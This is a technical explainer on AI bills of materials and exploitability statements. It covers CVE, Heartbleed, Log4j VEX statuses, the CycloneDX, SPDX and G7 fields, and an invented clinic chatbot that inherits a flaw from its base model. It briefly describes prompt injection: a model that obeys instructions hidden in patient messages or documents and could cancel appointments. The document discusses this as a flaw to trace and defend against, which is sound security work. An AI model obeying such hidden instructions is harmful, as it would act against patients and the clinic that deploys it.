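# AI bills of materials and exploitability statements for tracing inherited model flaws to deployments

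## How do bills of materials and exploitability statements work for ordinary software?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement is a machine-readable assertion that a named product is affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation with respect to one named security flaw. Both are useful when someone discloses a flaw in a widely used component and everyone who has built on it needs to know, preferably within hours, whether their own product is exposed. They can check an SBOM to see whether their product contains the component, and their supplier can issue a VEX statement to tell them whether the flaw affects the product.

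VEX grew out of a software transparency process convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later took over the work. Standards bodies and governments have since begun to extend the bill of materials to artificial intelligence as an AI-BOM, which also lists models, datasets and their origins. Bills of materials and VEX statements both rely on assumptions about flaws that are easiest to see in ordinary software, and whether they can do for a flawed language model what they do for a flawed library depends on those assumptions.

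### Components, identifiers and CVE numbers

A component is a unit of software that can be tracked on its own, such as a library, an operating-system package or a piece of firmware. Most components contain other components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), co-written with seventeen partner agencies, defines a dependency as a relationship between two components in which one is necessary for the other to operate. Dependencies form chains. For example, a web shop may depend on a web framework, which in turn depends on an encryption library that the shop's developers never added themselves. The library is then a transitive dependency of the shop, and without a list the developers can easily overlook it.

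A tool can look up a component only if the list and the vulnerability database use the same name for it. One common identifier is the package URL, or purl, which Ecma International's *Package-URL (PURL) specification* (2025) defines as a string of up to seven parts in the pattern `scheme:type/namespace/name@version?qualifiers#subpath`. Only the scheme (always `pkg`), the type and the name are required. For example, `pkg:pypi/django@1.11.1` identifies version 1.11.1 of the web framework Django, from the Python package index (AboutCode, 2026). The version is optional, but a purl without one is of little use for finding who still runs a faulty release. The other common identifier is the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a naming scheme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is built around vendor, product and version. An SBOM should also include a cryptographic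 hash of each component's executable file, a fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes.

The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number, so that researchers, suppliers and customers know they are discussing the same one. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a product has a vulnerability if somebody can exploit a weakness in it, or several weaknesses together, to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Organisations called numbering authorities assign the numbers, and many of them supply the affected products.

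### One flaw, from disclosure to statement

Many web servers use the OpenSSL library to encrypt their connections. On 7 April 2014 its developers published an advisory for CVE-2014-0160, a flaw soon known as Heartbleed. The code for the "heartbeat", a short message that keeps an encrypted connection alive, lacked a length check, so anyone at the other end could read up to 64 kilobytes of the program's memory. OpenSSL (2014) listed the affected releases, 1.0.1 through 1.0.1f and a beta of 1.0.2, and told users to upgrade to 1.0.1g. Those who could not upgrade immediately could recompile the library without the heartbeat feature.

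Version 1.0.1g is a version-pinned fix, a numbered release known to remove the flaw, so comparing version numbers shows who is still exposed. Nearly everything that follows depends on having such a number. Even here, though, the number can't show what leaked before the upgrade. An attacker could repeat the attack as often as necessary to collect passwords and secret keys, so US-CERT's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, the US government's alert, advised users to treat every key generated with a vulnerable version as compromised and to replace it after patching.

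If a supplier's SBOM lists OpenSSL 1.0.1f, a scanner compares that entry with the range of affected versions in the vulnerability database, finds a match and raises an alert. Nobody has to read source code, so the method scales to thousands of products but also goes wrong in predictable ways.

A version number doesn't always show whether software has been patched. In an update to Bruneau's *OpenSSL CVE-2014-0160 Fixed* (2014), Johannes Ullrich pointed out that the Linux distribution CentOS had a patch for Heartbleed that left OpenSSL's version number unchanged and updated only the compile time. A scanner that checked only the version number would have kept flagging machines that were already patched.

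Some database entries lack the list of affected products needed for a comparison. NIST used to try to add one to every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database. But submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST could not clear its backlog even though it processed a record of nearly 42,000 entries in 2025. Since 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) has routinely added these details only to CVEs that meet certain criteria. According to SecurityWeek (2026), those are flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, in software that federal agencies use, or in software that a presidential order classes as critical. A tool that relies on NIST's product lists will miss other flaws unless someone asks NIST to add the missing details or supplies them from elsewhere.

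Sometimes the match is correct but does not matter. The working group invented VEX for this case. NTIA's *Vulnerability-Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2021) observed that a flaw in an upstream component is often not exploitable in the finished product, because the build leaves out the faulty code or another part of the program blocks the attack. The developers of OpenVEX, one of the formats for these statements, expect false alerts to multiply as SBOMs make more components visible, and they see automation as the only remedy.

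Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160), a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, is the standard example, although it predates VEX. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (June 2022), which covers the reasons a supplier may give for "not affected", describes applications that used OpenSSL only to generate secure random numbers. These applications contained a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, including the faulty code, but they were not vulnerable because the random-number function never calls the heartbeat code. Today, the supplier of such an application could publish a VEX statement that lists the CVE, the product and its version, and the status "not affected" with the coded reason "vulnerable code not in execute path". The customer's scanner would read the statement and drop the alert.

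At the time, projects answered the question in prose. Django's *Security Advisory* told users that the bug did not affect Django directly but would affect most people who ran it, since their servers used OpenSSL. That advice was sensible, but it does not fit into one VEX statement, because the Django package was unaffected while a website running it on OpenSSL 1.0.1f was vulnerable. The author of a VEX statement has to decide whether the product is the package or the website.

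### What a statement has to contain

The reference text is CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023). A working group of suppliers, customers and public agencies drafted it, and it carries a notice that it is neither official CISA policy nor binding. Its central rule is that each VEX statement gives one status for one vulnerability across one or more products. Products with a different status need a separate statement.

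A VEX document contains the statements and needs an identifier, a version number, an author and the times of first issue and last update. The author must be a person or an organisation, and may be the supplier or a third party. A tool that generates statements is listed in a separate, optional field, so that someone remains responsible for the content. Products should have the same identifiers as in the SBOM, and the vulnerability should have a well-known one such as a CVE number, but the requirements let the author make up either identifier. An optional field names the subcomponent with the flaw, for the common case where the subcomponent is affected but the product containing it is not.

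CISA's earlier paper on use cases, *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (April 2022), illustrates the four statuses by following a fictional supplier through the disclosure of CVE-2021-44228, a real flaw in the Java logging library Log4j.

| Status | What the author asserts | What must go with it | Log4j example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not affected | The flaw does not affect the product, and nobody needs to do anything | A justification or, failing that, an impact statement in free text | Product ABC 4.2: the supplier removed the class with the vulnerable code before shipping |
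| Affected | The flaw affects the product, and the author recommends action | An action statement | Product DEF 1.0: customers should update to 1.1 |
| Fixed | The product contains a fix | Nothing further | Product DEF 1.1 |
| Under investigation | The author does not know yet | Nothing further, but an update should follow | Product GHI 17.4 |

Each example depends on a version number, and a vulnerability can have only one status for a given version of a product. Authors may give a range of versions instead of a list, though CISA advises them to list versions individually where they can, because ranges are hard for software to parse. CISA also warns about the phrase "all versions", because it includes future ones. For example, a supplier might declare all versions of a product unaffected by the Log4j flaw because the product is written in Rust and contains no Java. If the supplier later rewrites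 the product in Java and forgets to update the statement, the statement becomes unreliable.

There is no default status, so a reader cannot infer from a missing statement either that the product is safe or that it is exposed.

According to its documentation, the vulnerability-management tool DefectDojo deactivates a finding when the status is "not affected" or "fixed" and keeps it active when the status is "affected". If the status is "under investigation", the finding stays active but is marked as unverified. Findings with a status the tool does not recognise also stay active, so that a future revision of the format cannot silently hide a real vulnerability. "Not affected" is the risky status because it deactivates a finding without anyone having repaired anything, so the working group asked for reasons to accompany it.

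### The five justifications for "not affected"

The 2023 requirements contain five coded justifications, and the June 2022 paper has examples of each.

The simplest justification, "component not present", means that the product does not include the vulnerable component. For example, a program written entirely in Python and Elixir cannot contain Log4j, which is a Java library. This justification is useful when customers ask about a flaw in the news, or when a scanner wrongly reports the component, for instance because a container image's base layer included a package that a later layer removed.

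"Vulnerable code not present" covers products that include the component without its faulty code. The compiler may have removed the function, or the supplier may ship a version that predates the fault. A product with OpenSSL 1.0.1f compiled without heartbeats would also qualify.

The justification "vulnerable code not in execute path" means that the product contains the faulty code but never runs it. It applies to the random-number example, and to an old, unpatched program file that a supplier keeps on disk in case an update has to be undone. CISA warns against assuming a single path of execution, because an attacker may be able to divert it. The justification requires that the code can never run in this application, not just that it normally doesn't.

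"Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary" applies when the product uses the faulty code, but an attacker cannot trigger the fault without first exploiting another vulnerability. One example is a logging function that runs only during installation. Another is a device that has EternalBlue, a flaw in Windows file sharing, but has its file-sharing ports disabled and gives the user no access to the operating system to enable them.

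The last justification, "inline mitigations already exist", has the most demanding wording. It applies when the attacker can reach the faulty code but something else in the product stops the attack, such as a routine that cleans the input further upstream or a built-in firewall in front of an open file-sharing port. CISA requires that the attacker cannot subvert the protection, that the user cannot configure or disable it, and that the mitigations "completely prevent exploitation based on known attack vectors". A filter that stops only most attacks therefore does not qualify, though the promise covers only attack vectors known when the statement was made. The 2022 paper adds that a protection that neutralises a flaw in one product may fail to do so in another, and it does not cover chained attacks involving unknown weaknesses.

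For a memory error in a library, both halves of that condition are manageable. An engineer can trace the input to the faulty function, confirm that every route passes through the check, and sign the statement. The statement is still an assertion, and CISA says the recipient may accept it or not. The working group also left the list of justifications open to additions. If none of the five fits, an author can still declare "not affected" and explain why in free text, but a program cannot act on that explanation.

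The format of an exploitability statement does not guarantee that the reason given is correct. In SPDX's *VexNotAffectedVulnAssessmentRelationship*, a reference page for one of the formats, the sample record has the code for "component not present" next to a free-text remark that the product does not use the vulnerable part of the library. These are different reasons, and software would act on the code while a person would probably believe the remark.

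### The formats

The 2023 requirements prescribe content and leave the file format open. Four formats matter.

- The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard for whole security advisories with a VEX profile inside it; the consortium behind it won approval as an international standard, according to OASIS Open's *OASIS Common Security Advisory Framework v2.0 Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2025), and the Linux supplier Red Hat publishes its VEX files in it.
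- CycloneDX is an SBOM format that can also carry VEX information, with status and justification codes of its own that need translating.
- OpenVEX is a deliberately minimal format that identifies products by purl and works alongside any kind of SBOM.
- SPDX, the other widely used SBOM format, has a security profile that records a VEX statement as a typed link from a vulnerability to a product, such as "does not affect".

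### What absence from a bill of materials means

Readers can conclude nothing from a missing VEX statement, but they should be able to draw conclusions from a component's absence from an SBOM. Under the coverage rule in the July 2026 minimum elements, an SBOM should include every component of the software, including transitive dependencies at any depth. CISA and its partners explain that if the SBOM does not list the component associated with a newly reported vulnerability, the recipient should be able to conclude that the vulnerability does not affect them. A good SBOM thus lets recipients rule out thousands of flaws at once, including undiscovered ones, as a VEX statement of "component not present" would for a single flaw.

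The rule was weaker in the 2021 version, which asked only for top-level dependencies because the tools of the time could deliver little more. A recipient who did not find OpenSSL on such a list could conclude only that the product did not use it directly. Recipients still need the author to be open about gaps before they can infer that an unlisted component is absent. Authors should state where information is missing and whether they lack it or are withholding it, and recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if essential data has been withheld. A digital signature establishes who wrote the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is accurate or complete. The minimum elements do not cover accuracy or completeness either. The minimum elements document creates no legal duty, though some laws elsewhere require an SBOM.

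The one exception to the rule is that an SBOM may leave out files that are not code, which looks harmless for ordinary software. It may include those that affect security, such as configuration files, but it does not have to.

### Where a flaw can sit in an AI product

An AI product has the same parts as ordinary software, plus some others. The central one is the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A base model is a trained model that others adapt or build on. A derived model is one made from a base model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), merging it with another model, or quantising it (storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper machines). The serving framework is the software that loads the weights and runs the model. The deployer is the organisation that runs the model in a product or service.

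A bank might build a customer chatbot by fine-tuning an openly available base model on its own support transcripts, then adding instructions and a tool for looking up accounts. If the chatbot gives a customer somebody else's balance, the fault could lie in the base model, the fine-tuning, the instructions or the tool.

The flaw could be in the serving framework, if a bug there mixes up two customers' sessions. The framework is ordinary software with a name, a version and perhaps a purl. Its developers can request a CVE number and publish a corrected release, so the bank is in the same position as a company that uses OpenSSL 1.0.1f.

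The fault could lie in the model file, which stores the weights. Some file formats can carry code that runs when the framework loads the file. An attacker who had tampered with the bank's copy could use such code to interfere with the answers, even if the weights themselves were sound. Replacing the file with a clean copy removes the fault, and a hash can distinguish the two copies.

The flaw could lie in the application's own configuration, if the bank's developers gave the lookup tool access to every account when it needed only the account of the customer in the chat. This flaw isn't inherited, so no upstream supplier can announce it. It usually won't have a CVE number either. Under the CVE Program's rules, numbering authorities should count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented changes that an authorised user has made to the defaults.

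The flaw could also lie in the weights. The model may tend to obey instructions hidden in a message it is asked to read, and a stranger may have sent such a message. This is a behavioural flaw, a weakness in what the weights make the model do rather than an error in the code. If the tendency came with the base model, other derived models may share it under different names, version numbers and hashes, so a scanner that searches for the base model's identifier would miss them. A bill of materials may not help, since a file of weights would seem to fall under the exception for files that are not code. CISA and its partners acknowledge that AI systems may have components which the minimum elements do not capture, but they add no fields for them and refer readers to separate guidance from the G7 governments. The 2023 VEX requirements are broader. They allow statements about vulnerabilities that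 arise from hardware, specifications "or other causes", so a statement about weights is at least permissible, but whoever writes it would have to choose a justification from a list in which three of the five entries begin with the words "vulnerable code".

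## What do CycloneDX, SPDX and the G7 guidance record about a model?

CycloneDX and SPDX, the two widely used SBOM formats, both have fields for models and datasets. The G7 guidance, which the G7 governments' cybersecurity agencies published in May 2026, lists what an AI-BOM should contain in any format. All three have a place to name a derived model's base model. They differ in how easily a program can find and follow that entry, and none requires an author to fill it in.

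### A clinic's appointment assistant

In this invented example, a clinic runs an assistant that answers patients' messages and books their appointments. The contractor who built it started with Alder-8B, an open-weight base model, whose weights anyone can download. The contractor fine-tuned Alder-8B on old booking conversations to make `clinic-desk-8b`, then quantised it to about four bits per weight so that it would run on the clinic's own server. The resulting model, `clinic-desk-8b-q4`, runs on a serving framework. An input filter checks each message for signs of an attack before the model receives it. The assistant searches a document index to answer questions about opening hours or how to prepare for a blood test. When a patient picks a time, it calls a booking tool that writes to the clinic's calendar.

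Suppose someone discovers that Alder-8B tends to follow instructions hidden in its input text. The clinic has never downloaded Alder-8B, only `clinic-desk-8b-q4`, which has a different name, version and hash. The clinic needs a record linking this file to its base model, Alder-8B, to learn that the flaw may affect its assistant.

An ordinary SBOM can be complete and still lack that record. The clinic's model runs without a copy of Alder-8B, so the base model is an ancestor of the product, not a dependency. CISA has a workaround for source code. If developers have copied code from another project, the SBOM's author can list it as both a fork (a separately maintained copy) and a dependency. There is no similar advice for weights.

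### CycloneDX 1.7

CycloneDX started in 2017 in the OWASP community, which works on software security. Version 1.5, released in 2023, added a component type for models, a model card and a section on how a component was made. Version 1.6, released in 2024, mainly added material on cryptography and claims of compliance, but it also added a place in the model card to record energy use. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), the second edition of the standard ECMA-424, covers version 1.7.

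A model in CycloneDX is a component of the type `machine-learning-model`. It can have a name, version, purl and hashes, as a library can, plus a `modelCard`. A model card is a short structured report on what a model does and how well it does it. In CycloneDX it has three main parts:

- `modelParameters` covers the training approach, the task, the architecture, the datasets and the formats of input and output.
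- `quantitativeAnalysis` covers measured performance, with confidence intervals.
- `considerations` covers intended users and uses, technical limitations, performance trade-offs, ethical risks and the effects on groups at risk.

CycloneDX illustrates these fields with a fictional text-to-speech model that has a word error rate of 3.2% and performs poorly in languages other than English. The language weakness is recorded as a sentence in a list called `technicalLimitations`, without an identifier. The clinic's contractor could write in the same list that `clinic-desk-8b-q4` sometimes follows instructions in patients' messages. A person would understand the warning, but a scanner would not connect it with a disclosure about Alder-8B.

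CycloneDX records lineage in the `pedigree` field, which Ecma International defines as data on the lineage of software or on the process that created or altered it. Within this field, the `ancestors` list names the components from which the current one descends. The text-to-speech model in the example has one ancestor, `base-phoneme-model` version 0.9.0, with links to that model's card and to an account of how its makers produced it. The ancestor is a full component entry that can list its own ancestors, so an author can record a chain of any length. The entry could also include a purl and a hash, but the example has neither, so a tool would have to look for the base model by name and version, and two publishers can easily choose the same name.

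Datasets are separate components of the type `data`, and the model card points to them by an internal reference. In the same example, the version of the training data is "SNAPSHOT", so a reader can't tell which version the publisher used. If somebody later found poisoned records (examples planted to make a model misbehave) in one version of the dataset, this entry would not show whether the model was trained on them.

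The `formulation` section lists the workflows, tasks and steps used to make a component, including those used to train a model. It can hold the declared recipe and a log of what happened. Since a training recipe is often a trade secret, publishers can put it in a separate, linked document with tighter access control. The clinic might then see that its model descends from Alder-8B but not how it was fine-tuned.

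CycloneDX records details that have no dedicated field as free-form name-value pairs called properties, and its *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* defines official names for properties that concern models. `cdx:ai-ml:model:parameter:tune_method` records how the publisher adapted the model. Its suggested values include `full` for retraining all the weights, `rlhf` for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and `lora` for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. `cdx:ai-ml:model:hyperparameter:quantization` records the numerical precision of the weights.

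Shared property names are useful only if everyone spells them the same way. The taxonomy's table lists `tune_method`, but its sample code uses `tuning_method`. If someone copies the sample, a tool that searches for the official name, `tune_method`, will miss their record. Nothing will flag the error, because a property with an unknown name is still valid.

A bill of materials for the clinic assistant could include the following fragment. All names and hashes are invented.

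```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "components": [
    {
      "bom-ref": "model-on-server",
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "clinic-desk-8b-q4",
      "version": "2.1",
      "hashes": [{
        "alg": "SHA-256",
        "content": "7d3f0a91c4e85b2690ab17ce3f42d8605be2197a0cd4f6831a6e90b7254fc83d"
      }],
      "properties": [{
        "name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:hyperparameter:quantization",
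        "value": "q4_k_m"
      }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "clinic-desk-8b",
          "version": "2.1",
          "properties": [{
            "name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:parameter:tune_method",
            "value": "lora"
          }],
          "modelCard": {
            "modelParameters": {
              "datasets": [{ "ref": "booking-chats" }]
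            }
          },
          "pedigree": {
            "ancestors": [{
              "type": "machine-learning-model",
              "name": "alder-8b",
              "version": "1.0",
              "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/alder-8b@4e1c7a90b2d35f6886aa01c9e7d4f32b5c60178d"
            }]
          }
        }]
      }
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "booking-chats",
      "type": "data",
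      "name": "Booking conversations",
      "version": "2026-03"
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "server",
      "type": "framework",
      "name": "example-serve",
      "version": "0.9.2",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/example-serve@0.9.2"
    }
  ]
}
```

The outermost model entry is the file on the clinic's server. Its ancestor is the fine-tuned model, whose own ancestor is Alder-8B, with a purl that points to one exact revision on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A program that compares only the three top-level components with a vulnerability database will look up `clinic-desk-8b-q4`, the booking conversations and the serving framework, but not Alder-8B, unless its developers have programmed it to descend through both `pedigree` blocks. Even then, a match on Alder-8B is weaker evidence that the product is flawed than a match on the serving framework, because the product contains the framework's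 faulty code but only a descendant of Alder-8B, which may not have kept the flaw.

The other parts of the assistant fit fairly easily into CycloneDX. The document index can be another `data` component. If the input filter is a small classifier, it is a second `machine-learning-model` with its own pedigree and possibly its own inherited flaw. The booking tool belongs under `services`, which describes the external interfaces that software calls, their authentication requirements and the data that flows to and from them. A `compositions` section lets the author declare whether a list is complete, incomplete or of unknown completeness.

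Known flaws go in a `vulnerabilities` section, where an author can also give a VEX status. A separate document can refer to a component through a BOM-Link, a standard address made from the serial number and version of the bill of materials. The contractor could therefore issue a statement about the model months after delivering the bill of materials, without reissuing the bill.

### SPDX 3.0.1

SPDX began as a format for tracking software licences. SPDX 3.0.1 divides its fields into nine profiles, of which only the Core profile is mandatory. The AI profile covers models, and the Dataset profile covers datasets. A tool can conform to the Software profile without supporting either, so a customer's scanner may accept an SPDX file and ignore its model fields.

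The AI profile describes a model or an AI application as an `AIPackage`. It adds fifteen fields to those of an ordinary package:

- on what the model is for: `domain`, `typeOfModel` and `informationAboutApplication`
- on its training: `informationAboutTraining`, `modelDataPreprocessing` and `hyperparameter`
- on its performance: `metric`, `metricDecisionThreshold`, `modelExplainability` and `limitation`
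- on risk and compliance: `safetyRiskAssessment`, `standardCompliance`, `useSensitivePersonalInformation`, `autonomyType` and `energyConsumption`

All fifteen are optional. An `AIPackage` must have a name, version, supplier, release time, download location and primary purpose. The profile also requires exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence, which is the licence the author has found to apply. A conformant record of `clinic-desk-8b-q4` must therefore state its licence but can omit Alder-8B.

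Some fields are also easier for software to process than others. `energyConsumption` has separate entries for training, fine-tuning and use, each with a number and a unit. The fine-tuning method has no structured field, so it goes in free text under `informationAboutTraining`. Software could add up the energy that a hundred suppliers used for fine-tuning, but it could not reliably identify which of them had used LoRA.

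A `DatasetPackage` has thirteen fields of its own, and only `datasetType` (text, image, audio and so on) is required. Optional fields record details such as how the data was collected and processed, its size in bytes, known biases, whether it contains sensitive personal information and how it is updated. `datasetAvailability` has a value for datasets available only as a script, which users must run to collect the data from the web again. Two people who run the script a year apart may get different data under the same name.

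SPDX expresses lineage through relationships, which are typed links between two entries. For the clinic they would read as follows.

| From | Relationship | To |
|---|---|---|
| `alder-8b` | `ancestorOf` | `clinic-desk-8b` |
| `clinic-desk-8b` | `ancestorOf` | `clinic-desk-8b-q4` |
| `clinic-desk-8b` | `trainedOn` | `booking-chats` |

Another type, `testedOn`, links a model to the data used to evaluate it. Because the links are separate entries, a program can start at Alder-8B and follow every `ancestorOf` link to find all recorded descendants. Disclosures of flaws go in the same direction, from the original model to the models derived from it. In CycloneDX the usual starting point is the derived model, so the publisher of Alder-8B would first have to collect the bills of materials of everyone who had built on it. SPDX has a similar practical limit, since the program can follow only the links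 in the files it has.

`ancestorOf` does not show how one model came from another. SPDX used the same vocabulary for ordinary files long before it covered AI. SPDX's *Individual*, a page for an older version, defines the reverse link as meaning that an item belongs to the same lineage and is later, and gives a modified file as the example. Fine-tuning, merging, quantising and distilling (training one model to imitate another's output) all fit that description. These methods may differ a great deal in how much of a flaw they pass on, but an author can record which one was used only in a comment or in the training description.

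In SPDX, an author can link `ancestorOf` to the special entry `NoneElement` to assert that the model has no descendants, or to `NoAssertionElement` to make no claim about them. An author may use `NoAssertionElement` after trying and failing to find out, without having tried, or when choosing to provide no information. The clinic can't tell from this entry alone which is the case, although CISA asks authors to make that clear.

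The SPDX AI profile has a free-text field for known flaws, `limitation`, but SPDX does not guarantee that its contents are exhaustive. The Security profile's VEX statements can apply to models without any change to the format, because they let an author assess a `SoftwareArtifact`, a class that includes every `AIPackage`. An author can therefore link a vulnerability to `clinic-desk-8b-q4` with the status "affected", as for a library.

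On 26 January 2026, SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 for testing and warned that some features might change or disappear before the final release. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes updates to the AI and Dataset profiles and an increase in the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. Bennet, who co-chairs the group behind the two profiles, also announced a second candidate with work on the security of AI agents. SPDX's *Specifications* lists 3.0 as the current version, so 3.0.1 remains the safer basis for a record that other organisations have to read.

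### The G7 minimum elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidance followed a concept paper, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), hosted by the German agency BSI. Germany and Italy led the work, and agencies from France, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan took part, as did the European Commission. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the announcement by the French agency ANSSI, presents the result as guidelines on what people can reasonably expect from an SBOM for AI. The guidance's elements are voluntary and supplement those for ordinary SBOMs.

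There are fifty elements in seven clusters.

- **Metadata** (ten elements) describes the AI-BOM itself, including its author, signature, date and the tool that produced it.
- **System level properties** (nine) cover the whole AI system: its components, its intended application area, how data flows between its parts and what happens to users' data.
- **Models** (thirteen) cover each model's name, identifier, version, producer, description, hash, training and licence, among other details.
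- **Datasets properties** (ten) cover the content, origin, sensitivity, hash and licence of each dataset.
- **Infrastructure** (two) covers the software needed to run the system and a link to a list of its hardware.
- **Security properties** (four) cover security controls, certifications, a link to the producer's security contact file and vulnerability referencing.
- **Key performance indicators** (two) cover security metrics, such as resistance to manipulation, and operational ones, such as uptime.

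The G7 guidance includes lineage in the "model description" element, together with the model's capabilities and known limitations. Its examples of lineage are the predecessor model used for fine-tuning or distillation and any known derivative models. The clinic's contractor could meet this expectation with a sentence such as "fine-tuned from Alder-8B, then quantised". That is enough to answer a person who asks about lineage, but a program would need a way to extract the base model's name and match it to an identifier.

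The metadata cluster's dependency relationship is firmer and covers two cases: a component includes another, or is "largely derived from" another. The second case fits the clinic's model well, and it goes beyond the definition of a dependency that CISA and its partners published two months later. An author who follows both documents should therefore record Alder-8B as a source of the model, even though the assistant does not need Alder-8B to run. How much derivation counts as "largely" is not settled. A fine-tuned model plainly qualifies, but a model trained only on another model's answers may not, because it shares none of that model's weights. However, the description of lineage explicitly includes distillation.

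"Model producer" can partly show a model's lineage even when the description omits the base model, because it can list several companies, including those that did the original training and those that fine-tuned the model. For ordinary software, by contrast, CISA wants exactly one producer per component. If the contractor named both itself and Alder-8B's publisher, the clinic would at least know whose advisories to read.

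The definition of "model hash value" refers to an executable component, in wording carried over from ordinary SBOMs, but its example is a hash of the weights, the model file or other related artefacts. One supplier might therefore hash the weights and another the archive that contains them, producing different values for the same model. A hash also doesn't show which model a file was derived from. Quantising changes the stored numbers, so `clinic-desk-8b` and `clinic-desk-8b-q4` have unrelated hashes even though the second is a compressed copy of the first. The clinic can use the hash to check that it received the file the contractor sent, but not to discover that the file came from Alder-8B.

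The "vulnerability referencing" element links to databases or repositories with information on whether known vulnerabilities in the model or system are exploitable, so that users can decide whether to deploy it in a given context. The example given is a fixed link to the provider's security repository. The element doesn't prescribe a VEX document, vulnerability number or status. The linked information can be updated without changing the AI-BOM, but the clinic, or its software, has to visit the repository and work out what the entries mean for `clinic-desk-8b-q4`. The link will probably lead to the contractor's repository, where news about Alder-8B will appear only if the contractor is watching the base model's publisher.

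The group also considered an element for an AI system's level of autonomy, which would help to judge how much damage a compromise could do. It recognised that autonomy matters for security, particularly as AI agents spread, but decided against a separate element, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. The omission matters in the clinic's case, because a hidden instruction in a message might cancel a morning's appointments if the assistant can write to the calendar unaided, but is only a nuisance if the assistant can do no more than suggest a time for staff to confirm. SPDX does have a field for autonomy, `autonomyType`, although it accepts only "yes" for a fully automated system, "no" if a human takes part in any decision, or no assertion.

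### Lineage and known flaws side by side

| What the record can express | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 | G7 minimum elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | `pedigree.ancestors`, a full component entry that can contain further ancestors | `ancestorOf`, a link between two packages | Lineage within the model description, and a "largely derived from" relationship |
| Training data | A reference from the model card to a `data` component | `trainedOn`, a link to a `DatasetPackage` | Ten elements per dataset, including a hash and provenance |
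| Method of adaptation | `tune_method` and `quantization` properties, and `formulation` | Free text in `informationAboutTraining`, and `hyperparameter` | Model training properties, with a link to documentation as the example |
| Identity of the file | Optional `hashes` | Optional `verifiedUsing` | Model hash value and algorithm |
| Weaknesses in prose | `technicalLimitations` | `limitation` | Known limitations within the model description |
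| Named vulnerabilities | `vulnerabilities`, with a VEX status | VEX relationships from the Security profile | A link to a database or repository |

An author can satisfy the G7 elements with either format, because the group left implementation details open. For tracing inherited flaws, the most useful record would give Alder-8B an exact identifier, not just a name, in `pedigree.ancestors` or at one end of an `ancestorOf` link. Both formats allow this. The G7 guidance recommends at least one identifier for each model in the system, but this does not clearly cover an ancestor that is no longer part of the system.

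### Prompts, adapters and other moving parts

The system prompt is the instructions a developer places before every conversation. In the clinic, it might tell the model never to reveal another patient's appointments and to treat messages as requests, not commands. Two clinics could run the same weights with different system prompts, and one clinic's model could be easier for an attacker to manipulate than the other's, yet their bills of materials could be identical.

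None of the three schemes has a field specifically for the system prompt. CycloneDX has reserved the namespace `cdx:ai-ml:prompt` but has not defined any properties in it. An author can mark a component as a prompt template, and a tokeniser property records the chat template, which formats the turns of a conversation, but neither is quite the same as a system prompt. (The value `prompt` under `tune_method` is unrelated, since it refers to trained numbers that developers add to a model's input.) In SPDX, the system prompt could appear as an ordinary file or in the free text of `informationAboutApplication`. The G7 elements cover controls against prompt injection, meaning attacks that smuggle instructions into a model's input, but do not mention system prompts. An author could list one under the broad category "system components".

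A LoRA adapter is a small file of extra weights that can be merged into a model before deployment or loaded while the model is running. The clinic's contractor merged its adapter into the model before quantising it, so there was one finished file to record. A company serving fifty clinics might instead keep one copy of Alder-8B in memory and load each clinic's adapter as messages arrive. The `tune_method` property would show that LoRA was used, but not which adapter was used for which patient. Both formats allow an author to list every adapter as a separate model. But CISA wants a new SBOM for each software version or update, and a server can load another adapter without a new software release. The G7's "generation context" element at least records the stage at which the author produced the list. Its examples range from "before build" to "after build", though authors may use more specific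 terms.

CycloneDX comes closest to a solution with its operations bill of materials, an inventory of a running environment and its configuration. A deployer could generate one on the live server and include the prompt and the loaded adapters, but would have to generate a new one whenever either changed.

The document index changes too, perhaps every time the clinic revises a leaflet. A hash or version number recorded at delivery soon goes out of date. A document added later can also carry hidden instructions, as a patient's message can. The `datasetUpdateMechanism` field in SPDX describes how updates arrive but does not list them.

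If the clinic sent its messages to a hosted model instead of running its own, it would have no weights to hash. CycloneDX would record a service with an address. The G7 elements would record an external interface in the system's data flow, and would list the model's version or hash as "unknown" if the author could not obtain it. If the provider replaced the model behind that address, the clinic's bill of materials would still look correct.

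## Can a deployer find out which base model a product descends from?

The clinic's bill of materials lists Alder-8B only because the contractor declared it. A scanner can often find an undeclared library in a product because the library's files are still there. An undeclared base model leaves no such files, so the clinic must either trust the contractor or look for traces of Alder-8B in the weights and outputs of the model it runs.

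### What a hash can match

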